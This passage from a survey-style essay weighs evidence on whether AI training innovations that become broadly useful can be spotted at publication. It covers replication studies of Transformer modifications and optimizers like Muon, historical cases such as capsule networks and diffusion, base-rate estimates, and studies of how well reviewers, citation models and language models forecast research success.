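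All three are now common in large language models, so a 2021 test on small models identified changes that later spread. That is encouraging for early review, but the rule requiring a win on every measure was chosen in hindsight, and the published results may have prompted developers to adopt the winners.

Fedus and colleagues noticed that the helpful changes tended to be minor, to make the model larger or slower, or to come from people working in the same codebase. The last pattern is a concern because a technique may work best when its inventors use it in their own code. Noam Shazeer, a co-author, had proposed several of the gated units and had worked with Fedus on the Switch Transformer.

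The team considered five explanations for the failures. The codebase probably wasn't the cause, since a co-inventor of the Transformer had written its version of the model and other researchers had used it to get leading results. The choice of tasks also seemed an unlikely cause, since they covered most uses of Transformers in language. To check for programming errors, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the team's implementation was correct. The remaining explanations were a lack of tuning and a real failure to transfer.

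Fedus and colleagues tested the effect of tuning on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and can stop early on easy words. After brief training, its loss was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried improved on 2.40, and the better of them reached 2.265.

One case is not enough to judge the other variants. Batch normalization also failed in its first test on recurrent networks, then worked after some adjustments. Fedus and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should not need careful tuning. This standard matches the working definition of a general capability multiplier, but applying it will rule out some techniques that later turn out to work.

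### Nineteen newer changes and a measure of noise

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the exercise with newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. It tested 19 modifications, although its stated count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline. Each model was trained on 23 billion tokens with the same settings, then evaluated on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

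Training starts from random parameters, so two runs of the same design give slightly different results. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the baseline three times. Its average accuracy was 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. If we count only differences of more than two standard deviations, six changes raised accuracy, six lowered it and seven made no clear difference.

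With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by lowering the threshold for each comparison to 5%/19, or 0.26%. Two changes passed this stricter threshold. Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves one of the normalization steps, raised it by 0.7.

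The researchers then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Training failed for three of the changes, including HybridNorm, which failed with each of three random seeds.

| Result | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Tested at 1.2 billion parameters | 19 |
| Better than the baseline by more than two standard deviations | 6 |
| Passed the strict test | 2 |
| Passed the strict test and trained at 3 billion parameters | 1 |

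The count of one survivor out of 19 is probably too pessimistic. Seven promising changes finished training at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had made no clear difference at 1.2 billion parameters, yet one of those two ranked first at the larger size. However, all seven gains are measured against a single baseline run, so they are all overstated if that run happened to score low.

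The strict test was also more lenient than it looks, because it assumes that a standard deviation estimated from three runs is exact. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times. Comparing those runs directly with the three baseline runs gives a 0.53% chance that a difference this large would arise by luck, which is above the 0.26% threshold.

Some of the failures are open to doubt too. Hyper-connections lost 2 points, but Zhao and colleagues implemented only part of the technique, and the full version has done well in larger models. Attention Residuals lost 6 points, although its inventors report gains in large mixture-of-experts models. The study trained every model on one English-language collection, with texts of 1,024 tokens and fixed settings, so it shows only which changes work in one common setup.

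The choice of measure also mattered, because a small increase in loss could accompany a large drop in accuracy. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. On a test that requires finding the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero.

### Optimizers and weak baselines

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Most language models have used AdamW, which scales each parameter's change according to the recent size of its gradients. Many papers have proposed faster optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten, eight of which were claimed to double the speed of training.

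Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, including AdamW, they repeatedly tuned the settings one at a time until further changes made little improvement. They then estimated how many times as many training tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, which for a fixed model size is close to a compute-equivalent gain. No optimizer achieved a gain above about 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best managed about 1.1.

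Weak baselines explain much of the difference. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with no real advantage could therefore have appeared to double the speed if its inventors tuned it but not AdamW. The inventors of the optimizer Soap had tuned their baseline independently. They claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, which Wen and colleagues found was the claim closest to the measured result.

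Tuning the baseline doesn't always make a comparison fair. The Sophia paper claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW after tuning AdamW's learning rate, but its training code did not fully shuffle the data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters.

The same problem appeared earlier with an optimizer called LAMB, which was claimed to beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, when training the language model BERT with very large batches. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), a better-tuned Adam reached a loss of 1.277, compared with 1.342 for LAMB.

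Even careful comparisons can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested 11 optimizers on models with up to 720 million parameters and found that some were consistently worse than AdamW. It also ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues found the reverse and attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since their batches were at least four times as large as those in the other study's most thoroughly tuned experiments.

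### Muon: from speed contests to very large models

Muon is the most instructive exception. It came from Modded NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin et al., 2024) reports that the method improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35 and cut the record for training a CIFAR-10 image network from 3.3 seconds to 2.6.

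Most of a Transformer's parameters form matrices, and the gradient for a matrix often pushes strongly in a few directions and weakly in the others. AdamW treats every number in the matrix separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole and makes the push roughly equal in all directions. It does this by applying a polynomial to the matrix, usually five times, which changes the strength x of each direction to

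f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Two directions that start with strengths of 1 and 0.01 both end at about 0.70. This calculation is not specific to language, although some parameters, such as word vectors, still need AdamW.

In the first attempt to scale up Muon, its advantage over AdamW shrank with larger models and more data, according to *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some parameters grew too large, and the size of each update depended on the shape of the matrix being updated. The team shrank the parameters slightly at each step, as AdamW does, and rescaled the updates. With these fixes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute to match its performance, a 1.9-fold gain in compute efficiency.

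| Parameters | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.35 in time, over the previous record | Jordan and colleagues |
| 130 million | about 1.4 | Wen and colleagues |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3 | Wen and colleagues |
| 399 million to 1.5 billion | about 1.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 | Wen and colleagues |
| 7 billion | slightly below 1 (projected) | Wen and colleagues |

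The Moonshot team had searched for good AdamW settings, so a weak baseline does not obviously explain its higher figure, though Wen and colleagues tuned more settings. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives a gain of 1.55, between the two earlier estimates. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, but 1.2 to 1.3 for a modified version of Muon.

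Moonshot's curves also suggest that the gain declines with scale. The loss fell as C^(−0.054) with AdamW and as C^(−0.052) with Muon. By the formula in the first section, the gain is then proportional to C^(1 − 0.054/0.052), or about C^(−0.04), so it shrinks by 8 or 9% with each tenfold increase in compute. Over a 10,000-fold increase, a gain of 1.9 would fall to about 1.3, although this is a long extrapolation from two nearly equal exponents.

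The projection that any advantage would disappear at 7 billion parameters now looks too pessimistic. In the 2026 follow-up, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a loss 0.04 lower with the modified Muon than with AdamW. Liu and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with each optimizer, and after 1.2 trillion tokens the Muon version was ahead on 10 of 11 tests. However, they compared the two before the learning rate had finished decaying, and Wen and colleagues warn that rankings can change in that final phase.

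The largest comparison, NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), covers mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion total parameters. At 30 billion, Muon was ahead of AdamW in general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and level with it in coding. At 72 billion, Muon was ahead in everything except mathematics, where it scored 80.8 against AdamW's 84.0. The researchers used a matching rule to transfer learning rates from one optimizer to the other instead of tuning each separately, and they give no speedup factor.

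Developers had already begun to use Muon for very large models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with it on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate version of Muon's polynomial step. Even a 1.1x gain saves a lot of money on runs this large. Khona and colleagues also found that Muon handled batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse as batches grew. Larger batches let developers spread training over more chips, a benefit that token counts don't measure.

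Muon also helps outside language, although its extra calculations take time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared it with AdamW on small language and image models, and Muon won all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. Measured by time, it was ahead only on images, because the standard version took up more than half of the training time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon did better per training step at every size from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but the extra time cancelled some or all of the advantage. Liu and colleagues put an optimizer's usual share of the time at 1 to 3% in large-scale training, so better engineering can remove much of the extra time. Muon's gains therefore seem broad but modest, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most single changes gain less than a factor of two.

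Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, wrote "I only trust speedruns," according to a post by varunneal. This is reasonable because the baseline in a speed contest is the current record, which rivals have every reason to tune. Muon's speedup in the contest was 1.35 times, close to the 1.4 times that Wen and colleagues later measured at a similar model size, while many papers about other optimizers had claimed 2 times. But the contest could not reveal the two fixes that larger models needed, and we don't know how many other winning tricks failed to scale.

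### Capsule networks

Capsule networks, with which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton attracted wide attention in October 2017, had the opposite fate. Their network replaced single numbers with small vectors, called capsules, that could record an object's position and tilt as well as its presence. Capsules in one layer predicted the contents of capsules in the next, and a routing procedure strengthened the predictions that agreed. The argument sounded general, since an object stays the same when it moves or turns, and a network that represents this should cope better with new views.

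The first results partly supported the idea behind capsule networks. After training on ordinary handwritten digits, a capsule network recognised 79% of distorted ones, compared with 66% for a convolutional network that did equally well on the originals. On CIFAR-10, however, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, while a single residual network had already reached 4.62%. The routing between capsules was also slow on hardware built for large matrix multiplications. Researchers proposed many variants, but capsules never became a standard part of image or language models.

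A reviewer in 2017 could have seen the weak CIFAR-10 result, but it would not have been decisive, because the first translation network with attention had also performed worse than an established system.

### A rough base rate

The share of changes that succeed under strict criteria is similar in the three main comparisons. Six of the 51 variants in the 2021 study (12%) beat the baseline on every measure. One of the 19 changes in the 2026 study (5%) passed the strict test and trained at the larger size. Of the ten rivals to AdamW that Wen and colleagues tested, only Muon (10%) has clear evidence of use in very large models. Under lenient criteria, about 30% of the changes in the first two studies helped.

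These shares cover only techniques that were already notable enough for someone to rebuild, and most of the tests involved only language. To estimate the base rate among all proposals, we need two more numbers, which we can only guess. Suppose that 2% to 10% of proposed techniques become notable enough for such a study, and that 10% to 50% of those that pass also help on many unrelated tasks.

| | Notable | Pass a strict test | General | Base rate |
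|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 2% | 5% | 10% | 0.01% |
| High estimate | 10% | 12% | 50% | 0.6% |

The base rate would then be between 1 in 10,000 and 6 in 1,000, with 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable middle value. At that rate, even careful screening would flag more ordinary papers than multipliers.

The range could easily be wrong. The counts are small, so if 2 of 19 changes pass a test, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. Variants of one idea also tend to succeed or fail together, which adds to the uncertainty. The calculation assumes that obscure proposals contain no multipliers, yet a list of notable techniques drawn up in 2018 might well have omitted diffusion. Tests with fixed settings and small models will have missed some techniques that need tuning or scale. The studies cover changes to networks and optimizers, so they are weak evidence of how often a new way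 of generating data or learning from feedback becomes general.

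## What the cases have in common and where they differ

If only about 1 in 1,000 proposed techniques becomes a general capability multiplier, a sign visible at publication is useful only if it is far more common among multipliers than among ordinary proposals. Readers can look for such signs in the six cases, then check how common they are among the proposals that did not spread.

### The cases side by side

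Attention and diffusion have two rows each because a later paper on each technique changed what readers could expect. Years to wide use are counted from the paper to regular use on several unrelated kinds of task, so they are approximate.

| Paper | Original task | Claimed reach | Reviewers | Years to wide use | What had to change first | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 2014 | Translation | Better translation | Unknown | 1 | Nothing, for use as a component | Inferable |
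| Transformer, 2017 | Translation | Images, audio, video | Instant impact on language; silent on other fields | 3 | Larger image collections | Stated |
| Residual connections, 2015 | Image recognition | Vision and "non-vision problems" | Unknown | Under 1 | Nothing | Inferable |
| Batch normalization, 2015 | Image recognition | Recurrent networks | Unknown | 2 to 3 | For text, averages within one example | Function inferable, later form hidden |
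| Diffusion, 2015 | Small images, artificial data | Data of "arbitrary form" | Unknown | 5 to 8 | Simpler loss, better networks | Stated, usefulness hidden |
| Diffusion, 2020 | Image generation | Other kinds of data | Good pictures, perhaps too slow | Up to 3 | Faster generation | Inferable, size hidden |
| Human preferences, 2017 | Simulated robots, video games | Complex real-world tasks | Will get attention, but incremental | 5 | Large pretrained language models | Inferable, size hidden |
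| GRPO, 2024 | Mathematics | Nothing beyond mathematics | Unknown | 1 | Strong base models, longer answers | Inferable |

The papers' claims were a poor guide to what happened next. The 2015 diffusion paper made the broadest claim, but its technique took the longest to spread. The GRPO paper claimed nothing beyond mathematics for its algorithm, which spread within a year. Narang and colleagues point out in their study of 51 Transformer variants that people who improve one machine learning system usually hope the change will help on every task the system can handle.

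Reviewers were not much better at picking out the multipliers. One reviewer of Jonathan Ho and colleagues' 2020 diffusion paper praised it for making an intriguing older idea work, but worried that 1,000 steps per picture might be too slow in practice. Another could not see what advantage the method had over adversarial networks. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, the algorithm was the same as Song and Ermon's, apart from its settings and network design. Nobody mentioned sound, proteins or any other kind of data besides images.

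One NIPS reviewer of the capsule network paper, *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), thought the idea could "really take off", while a reviewer at the same conference called Christiano and colleagues' paper on learning from human preferences a trivial extension of earlier work. The other two capsule reviewers were more cautious, noting weak results on CIFAR-10 photographs, and one complained that the paper had thoroughly tested only digits. The two papers are also close in academic influence. In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked the capsule paper 14th and the human preferences paper 15th among the most influential papers of that conference.

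### Six signs a reader could check

The next table scores each paper on what it showed at the time:

- **Shared obstacle:** the problem also arises in networks for unrelated tasks.
- **Any data:** the technique assumes little about whether the data are text, pictures or something else.
- **Small change:** people can add it to an existing system without rebuilding the rest.
- **Hardware:** it suits chips that do many calculations at once.
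- **Scale:** the paper showed a larger gain for larger models.
- **Several tasks:** the paper tested unrelated tasks ("partly" means different tasks in one field, or only simple data).

The total counts "yes" as 1 and "partly" as ½. The last two rows list techniques that did not spread or transfer. Sigmoid attention, which replaces the softmax in attention, had the worst result in Zhao and colleagues' tests, although its inventors had reported good results on language, images and speech.

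| Technique | Shared obstacle | Any data | Small change | Hardware | Scale | Several tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 2014 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | 3 |
| Transformer, 2017 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | partly | 3½ |
| Residual connections | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | 5½ |
| Batch normalization | yes | partly | yes | partly | no | no | 3 |
| Diffusion, 2015 | yes | yes | no | partly | no | partly | 3 |
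| Diffusion, 2020 | yes | partly | no | partly | no | no | 2 |
| Human preferences | yes | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | 3½ |
| GRPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 4 |
| Capsule networks | partly | no | no | no | no | partly | 1 |
| Sigmoid attention | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4½ |

Every multiplier addressed a shared obstacle, but so did many proposals that failed. Training is slow for every large network, and all ten rivals to AdamW that Wen and colleagues tested were meant to speed it up, yet only Muon clearly caught on. An obstacle is also easier to recognise once someone has removed it. One reviewer of the capsule network paper asked whether the new routing was needed, since residual networks might already do the same job implicitly.

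The sign that most clearly sets capsule networks apart is making few assumptions about data, which they lack. Their design assumes that a scene contains objects, that objects have parts, and that each part has properties such as a position and an angle, which suits pictures much better than sentences. But this sign doesn't help identify failed changes to the Transformer, because nearly all of them work on any data that a Transformer can handle.

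The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it will become a general capability multiplier. The Transformer and diffusion both became multipliers, although the Transformer replaced a whole network and diffusion replaced the procedure for training and using one. The 19 modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested all fitted into a standard Transformer and kept the computation per step within 0.13% of the baseline, but 13 of them brought no clear improvement.

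Only the residual network paper showed a gain that grew with size, from 0.06 percentage points at 18 layers to 3.5 at 34. Researchers seldom test for such growth, but it may also be rare. Gundlach and colleagues identified only two cases among the innovations they studied: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between parameters and training data. A reviewer who waited for a growing gain would have missed useful later refinements such as RMSNorm.

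Testing at two sizes may not be conclusive. For the seven promising changes that Zhao and colleagues trained at both sizes, the correlation between the two sets of rankings was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few changes. Whether a change helped or hurt was more consistent, since two clear failures also did worse than the baseline at the larger size.

None of the eight multiplier papers gets a full "yes" for testing on several tasks, so requiring one would have excluded them all. Wider testing is more useful for exposing failures. Narang and colleagues found that three modifications, including transparent attention, did worse than the baseline in models pretrained and then adapted to other tasks, but not in models trained only to translate.

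Capsule networks have the lowest total whether "partly" counts as "yes" or "no". Sigmoid attention scores higher than every multiplier except residual connections, though its failure came from one fixed training recipe. The signs can therefore help rule out a technique that is tied to one kind of data and runs badly on common chips, but they cannot distinguish a multiplier from a neat modification that brings no gain.

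The obstacle sign may predict better if it counts only techniques that made something work that had been failing. Several multipliers did this, such as by translating long sentences, training very deep networks, using high learning rates, or teaching a backflip for which nobody had a reward formula. Most failed modifications tried to improve a Transformer that already trained well. GRPO doesn't fit, because it mainly reduced the computing resources a working method needed. The pattern also comes from the cases it is supposed to explain, so it needs testing on others.

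### Inventions that need other inventions

Economists have studied a similar question about inventions such as the steam engine and the electric motor. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general-purpose technologies as those that spread to most sectors, keep improving, and make further invention easier in the sectors that use them. The benefits often arrive late because users have to make other changes first. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machinery to take advantage of them.

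The delays in the first table fit this account. Residual connections, and attention as a component, needed no further inventions and spread within about a year. Diffusion and learning from human preferences needed several further inventions and took at least five years. GRPO also needed a better base model, but DeepSeek had one ready within a year. Some of this fit is unavoidable, because anyone who knows a technique took five years to spread will look for something that was missing.

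The theory's other criteria are less useful for prediction. Wide spread is the outcome a reviewer is trying to predict. Continued improvement fits normalization well, but the residual connection kept its original form for about a decade and still became nearly universal. The idea of missing inventions is more useful, because a reviewer can ask what would have to exist for a technique to work elsewhere and whether anyone is building it.

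### Ideas that suit the hardware

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is deep neural networks. Most of their components existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the matrix multiplications they require. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

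The Transformer fits this account well, since its inventors wanted a network that would make better use of GPUs. Capsule networks also fit, since they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) attributes the slowness to software and chips designed around a few large, fixed operations, which make unusual ideas harder to explore.

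Hardware is only part of the explanation. Capsule networks also made more errors than residual networks on CIFAR-10, although faster hardware might have helped researchers improve them. The 2014 version of attention spread despite being attached to a slow recurrent network, and diffusion spread even though early models needed up to 1,000 consecutive steps to make a picture. Most of the 19 modifications failed despite fitting the hardware well.

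*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to text diffusion, suggesting that developers might neglect it because their hardware favours Transformers. Hardware seems unlikely to be the main problem. Most text diffusion models are themselves Transformers, and their 3- to 13-fold disadvantage in training is measured in operations, so it does not depend on how fast a chip performs them.

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But reviewers can check how well a technique fits existing hardware when it is published, and that fit changes slowly. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million, which encourages manufacturers to design for models that already have customers.

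### Methods that use more computation

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes more broadly from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. For example, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in an understanding of the game. Sutton advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and capsule networks do roughly that.

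The rule has also held in a case that Sutton did not choose. His essay lists convolution among the few assumptions still built into modern vision systems. Nineteen months later, the Vision Transformer succeeded without most of that assumption too.

Learning from human preferences fits Sutton's rule less well, because it depends on human judgement, which does not get cheaper as chips improve. It succeeded anyway, though developers have since replaced many human judges with models and automatic checks, as the rule would suggest. The rule is also too broad to identify which general methods will succeed. Sigmoid attention and the ten rivals to AdamW contain no human knowledge of any subject, yet most of them brought little or no benefit.

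The pattern may also depend on growing compute budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because compute was increasing. If compute stopped growing, they might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The successes of the past decade would then be a weaker guide to which techniques will matter.

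### How much weight the comparison can bear

All six cases are successes, so they cannot show how often a sign appears among ordinary papers. The failures are not typical either, because Zhao and colleagues chose only modifications with at least one published test on a model of 500 million parameters or more, and most came with a claimed gain. The signs might better distinguish successes from the much larger number of obscure papers, but nobody has scored those.

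The scores also depend on hindsight. Knowing that attention later worked on photographs makes it easy to describe its input as "any set of vectors". A reader in 2014 might have seen it as a way to align words and scored it "partly". Blind scoring would require people who know the field but not the outcome, and it is too late to find them for techniques this famous.

Finally, the six techniques succeeded partly inside the same models, so they provide much less evidence than six independent successes would. The Transformer and the 2020 diffusion network both contain attention, residual connections and normalization, while learning from human preferences and GRPO became important by improving large Transformers. The gains also overlap. Multiplying the gains from individual changes since the LSTM gives 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9 for the changes together.

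## How well people and models predict research outcomes

Predictions test foresight better than scores given in hindsight. Researchers have measured how well reviewers, citation models and language models predict outcomes related to generality, but no study covered here asked anyone to predict generality itself.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) picked 170 of its 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Four papers dropped out before review. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) reports the decisions on the other 166.

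| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, compared with about 39% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rates. Even so, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

In 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, it repeated the experiment with another random 10% of papers (NeurIPS, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of these papers. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the review process. The analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices, which is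 discouraging for anyone trying to identify something much rarer than an acceptable paper.

The 2021 figure may slightly overstate the disagreement between reviewers. NeurIPS found that for 50 of the duplicated papers, the authors answered only the reviews of the copy with the higher average score, which probably made the two decisions more likely to differ.

Agreement between committees doesn't show that either was right. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, checked the papers' citations seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Among accepted papers, review scores had no correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Part of this difference may be statistical, because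 accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range.

Senior experts may not do much better than junior ones. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 editors and board members of management journals to judge which of four tiers of journal had published each of a set of research ideas, from descriptions with the methods and results removed. Individually, they were right 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Excluding ties, a majority vote was right 41.6% of the time for this group and 40.8% for 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Neither career stage nor confidence predicted who would be right.

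A small language model trained on 4,479 earlier management papers reached 59.2% on the same task. But it was predicting journal editors' decisions, so it learned what editors prefer rather than which ideas work.

### Predictions from citations

In 2013 Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási published a formula for the number of citations a paper has gathered t years after publication:

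c(t) = m · [exp(λ · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ sets how soon the citations arrive, σ sets how long they keep coming, and λ measures the paper's appeal relative to others. The constant m is about 30, roughly the number of references in a typical paper. As t grows, the citation total approaches m(e^λ − 1), which is 52 if λ is 1 and 192 if λ is 2.

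Estimating μ, σ and λ for a paper requires several years of its citations. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks repeated the analysis in 2014 and found that, even with those data, the forecasts had enormous errors for some papers. Using early citations directly to forecast later ones worked better.

In 2021, James Weis and Joseph Jacobson presented a system for identifying influential biotechnology papers early. It learned from a network of papers, authors and journals to predict which papers would be in the top 5% by a measure of influence five years after publication. In a retrospective test, it identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies. That sensitivity is high, but a test on known successes doesn't measure how many false alarms the system would raise. The top 5% also contains far more papers than there are landmark technologies.

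Critics worried that such systems would favour researchers who were already well connected. Gong and colleagues similarly object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks.

Some important papers receive little attention for decades. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues scored 22 million papers for delayed recognition. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to those in its peak year, then added up how far the actual count fell below the line each year, giving more weight to years with few citations. A paper with 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 citations in successive years scores 0, while one with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 12 scores 3 + 6 + 9 = 18.

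Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between these "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is not limited to a few unusual papers. Researchers in another discipline often revived the paper. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, became widely cited only about a century later, a much longer delay than diffusion's five years.

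Another measure, the disruption index, is higher when later papers cite a work without citing its predecessors. *Citations Are Late* (2026) points out that the usual version requires a five-year wait, and proposes having a language model read new abstracts for signs that researchers are challenging the dominant approach or reporting its limits. This could reveal a shift sooner, but only after other researchers have started writing about the shift.

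| Method | What it needs | Available on publication day? |
|---|---|---|
| Citation formula | Several years of the paper's citations | No |
| Biotechnology warning system | Author and journal records, early citations | Partly |
| Delayed-recognition score | Citations up to the peak year | No |
| Disruption index | Five years of citations | No |

### Which of two ideas will work better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments. Each question gave a research goal and descriptions of two methods, without results, and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. The test set contained 1,585 pairs from AI conference papers. At least one method in each pair appeared after June 1, 2024, the training data cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

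GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time after training on 6,000 earlier pairs, with summaries of related older papers to consult. Without that training it scored 51.9%. That was probably somewhat better than guessing, because an answer counted only if the model chose the same method when the order of the two descriptions was swapped, and picking at random each time would score 25%.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts on language models, five for each of five topics, and compared them with the trained system on 45 pairs.

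| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 64.4% |

The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each answer and did no better than chance. But the gap between their majority vote and the system is only seven pairs, so luck could account for much of it.

The final test used ideas that no model could have read about. Researchers in an earlier project had implemented 35 new prompting ideas, spending about 103 hours on each. Excluding ties left 33 ideas, and the system correctly predicted whether the idea beat its baseline in 21 cases (63.6%). With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 47% and 78%. If most new ideas fail, a rule that always predicted that the baseline would win might do as well.

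In one robustness check, the system tended to prefer methods tailored to a particular domain or task. It was right 80.6% of the time when the more specialised method had won, but only 62.0% of the time when the less specialised one had. A reviewer using such a system to find general techniques would need to correct for this preference.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,619 of the pairs and kept 869 for testing. They also collected 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. To get credit for a pair, a model again had to give the same answer whichever idea came first.

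| Test | Trained small model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, same years as the training data | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Other fields, 2024 or later | 45.7% | 46.0% |

The training and test ideas in the first row came from the same years, so that row does not test prediction of the future. In the second row, the small model's advantage disappears. These pairs differ from the training data in both field and date, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Either would be a problem for a safety review, because reviewers have to judge new papers and how they might affect other fields.

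### Which papers will people cite?

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to read two titles and abstracts and pick the paper with more citations. After training on 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, their best model was right on 83.1% of 904 pairs from 2025, up from 71.7% before training. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, so the model could not succeed only by favouring older papers or popular fields.

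*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers, includes a harder version of this task, in which a program must predict how many citations a paper will receive in its first 12 months. The best method came from an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own prediction programs. That method's forecasts had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual numbers, where 1 would be perfect. They were off by an average of 4.3 citations, although the average paper received only about 6.

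When Ajith and colleagues compared the papers' rank order instead of exact numbers, the correlation rose to 0.53. Under a common statistical assumption, this corresponds to picking the more cited of two random papers about 68% of the time. Tong and colleagues' higher figure is partly due to easier questions, because they chose pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations.

The difference between the two correlations suggests that the program was better at ranking papers than at predicting how much more successful the top papers would be than the rest. Papers that introduce multipliers belong to that top group. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) describes paradigm-shifting discoveries as "a tail phenomenon", so good average accuracy on ordinary papers may reveal little about how well such discoveries can be predicted.

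### What will researchers do next?

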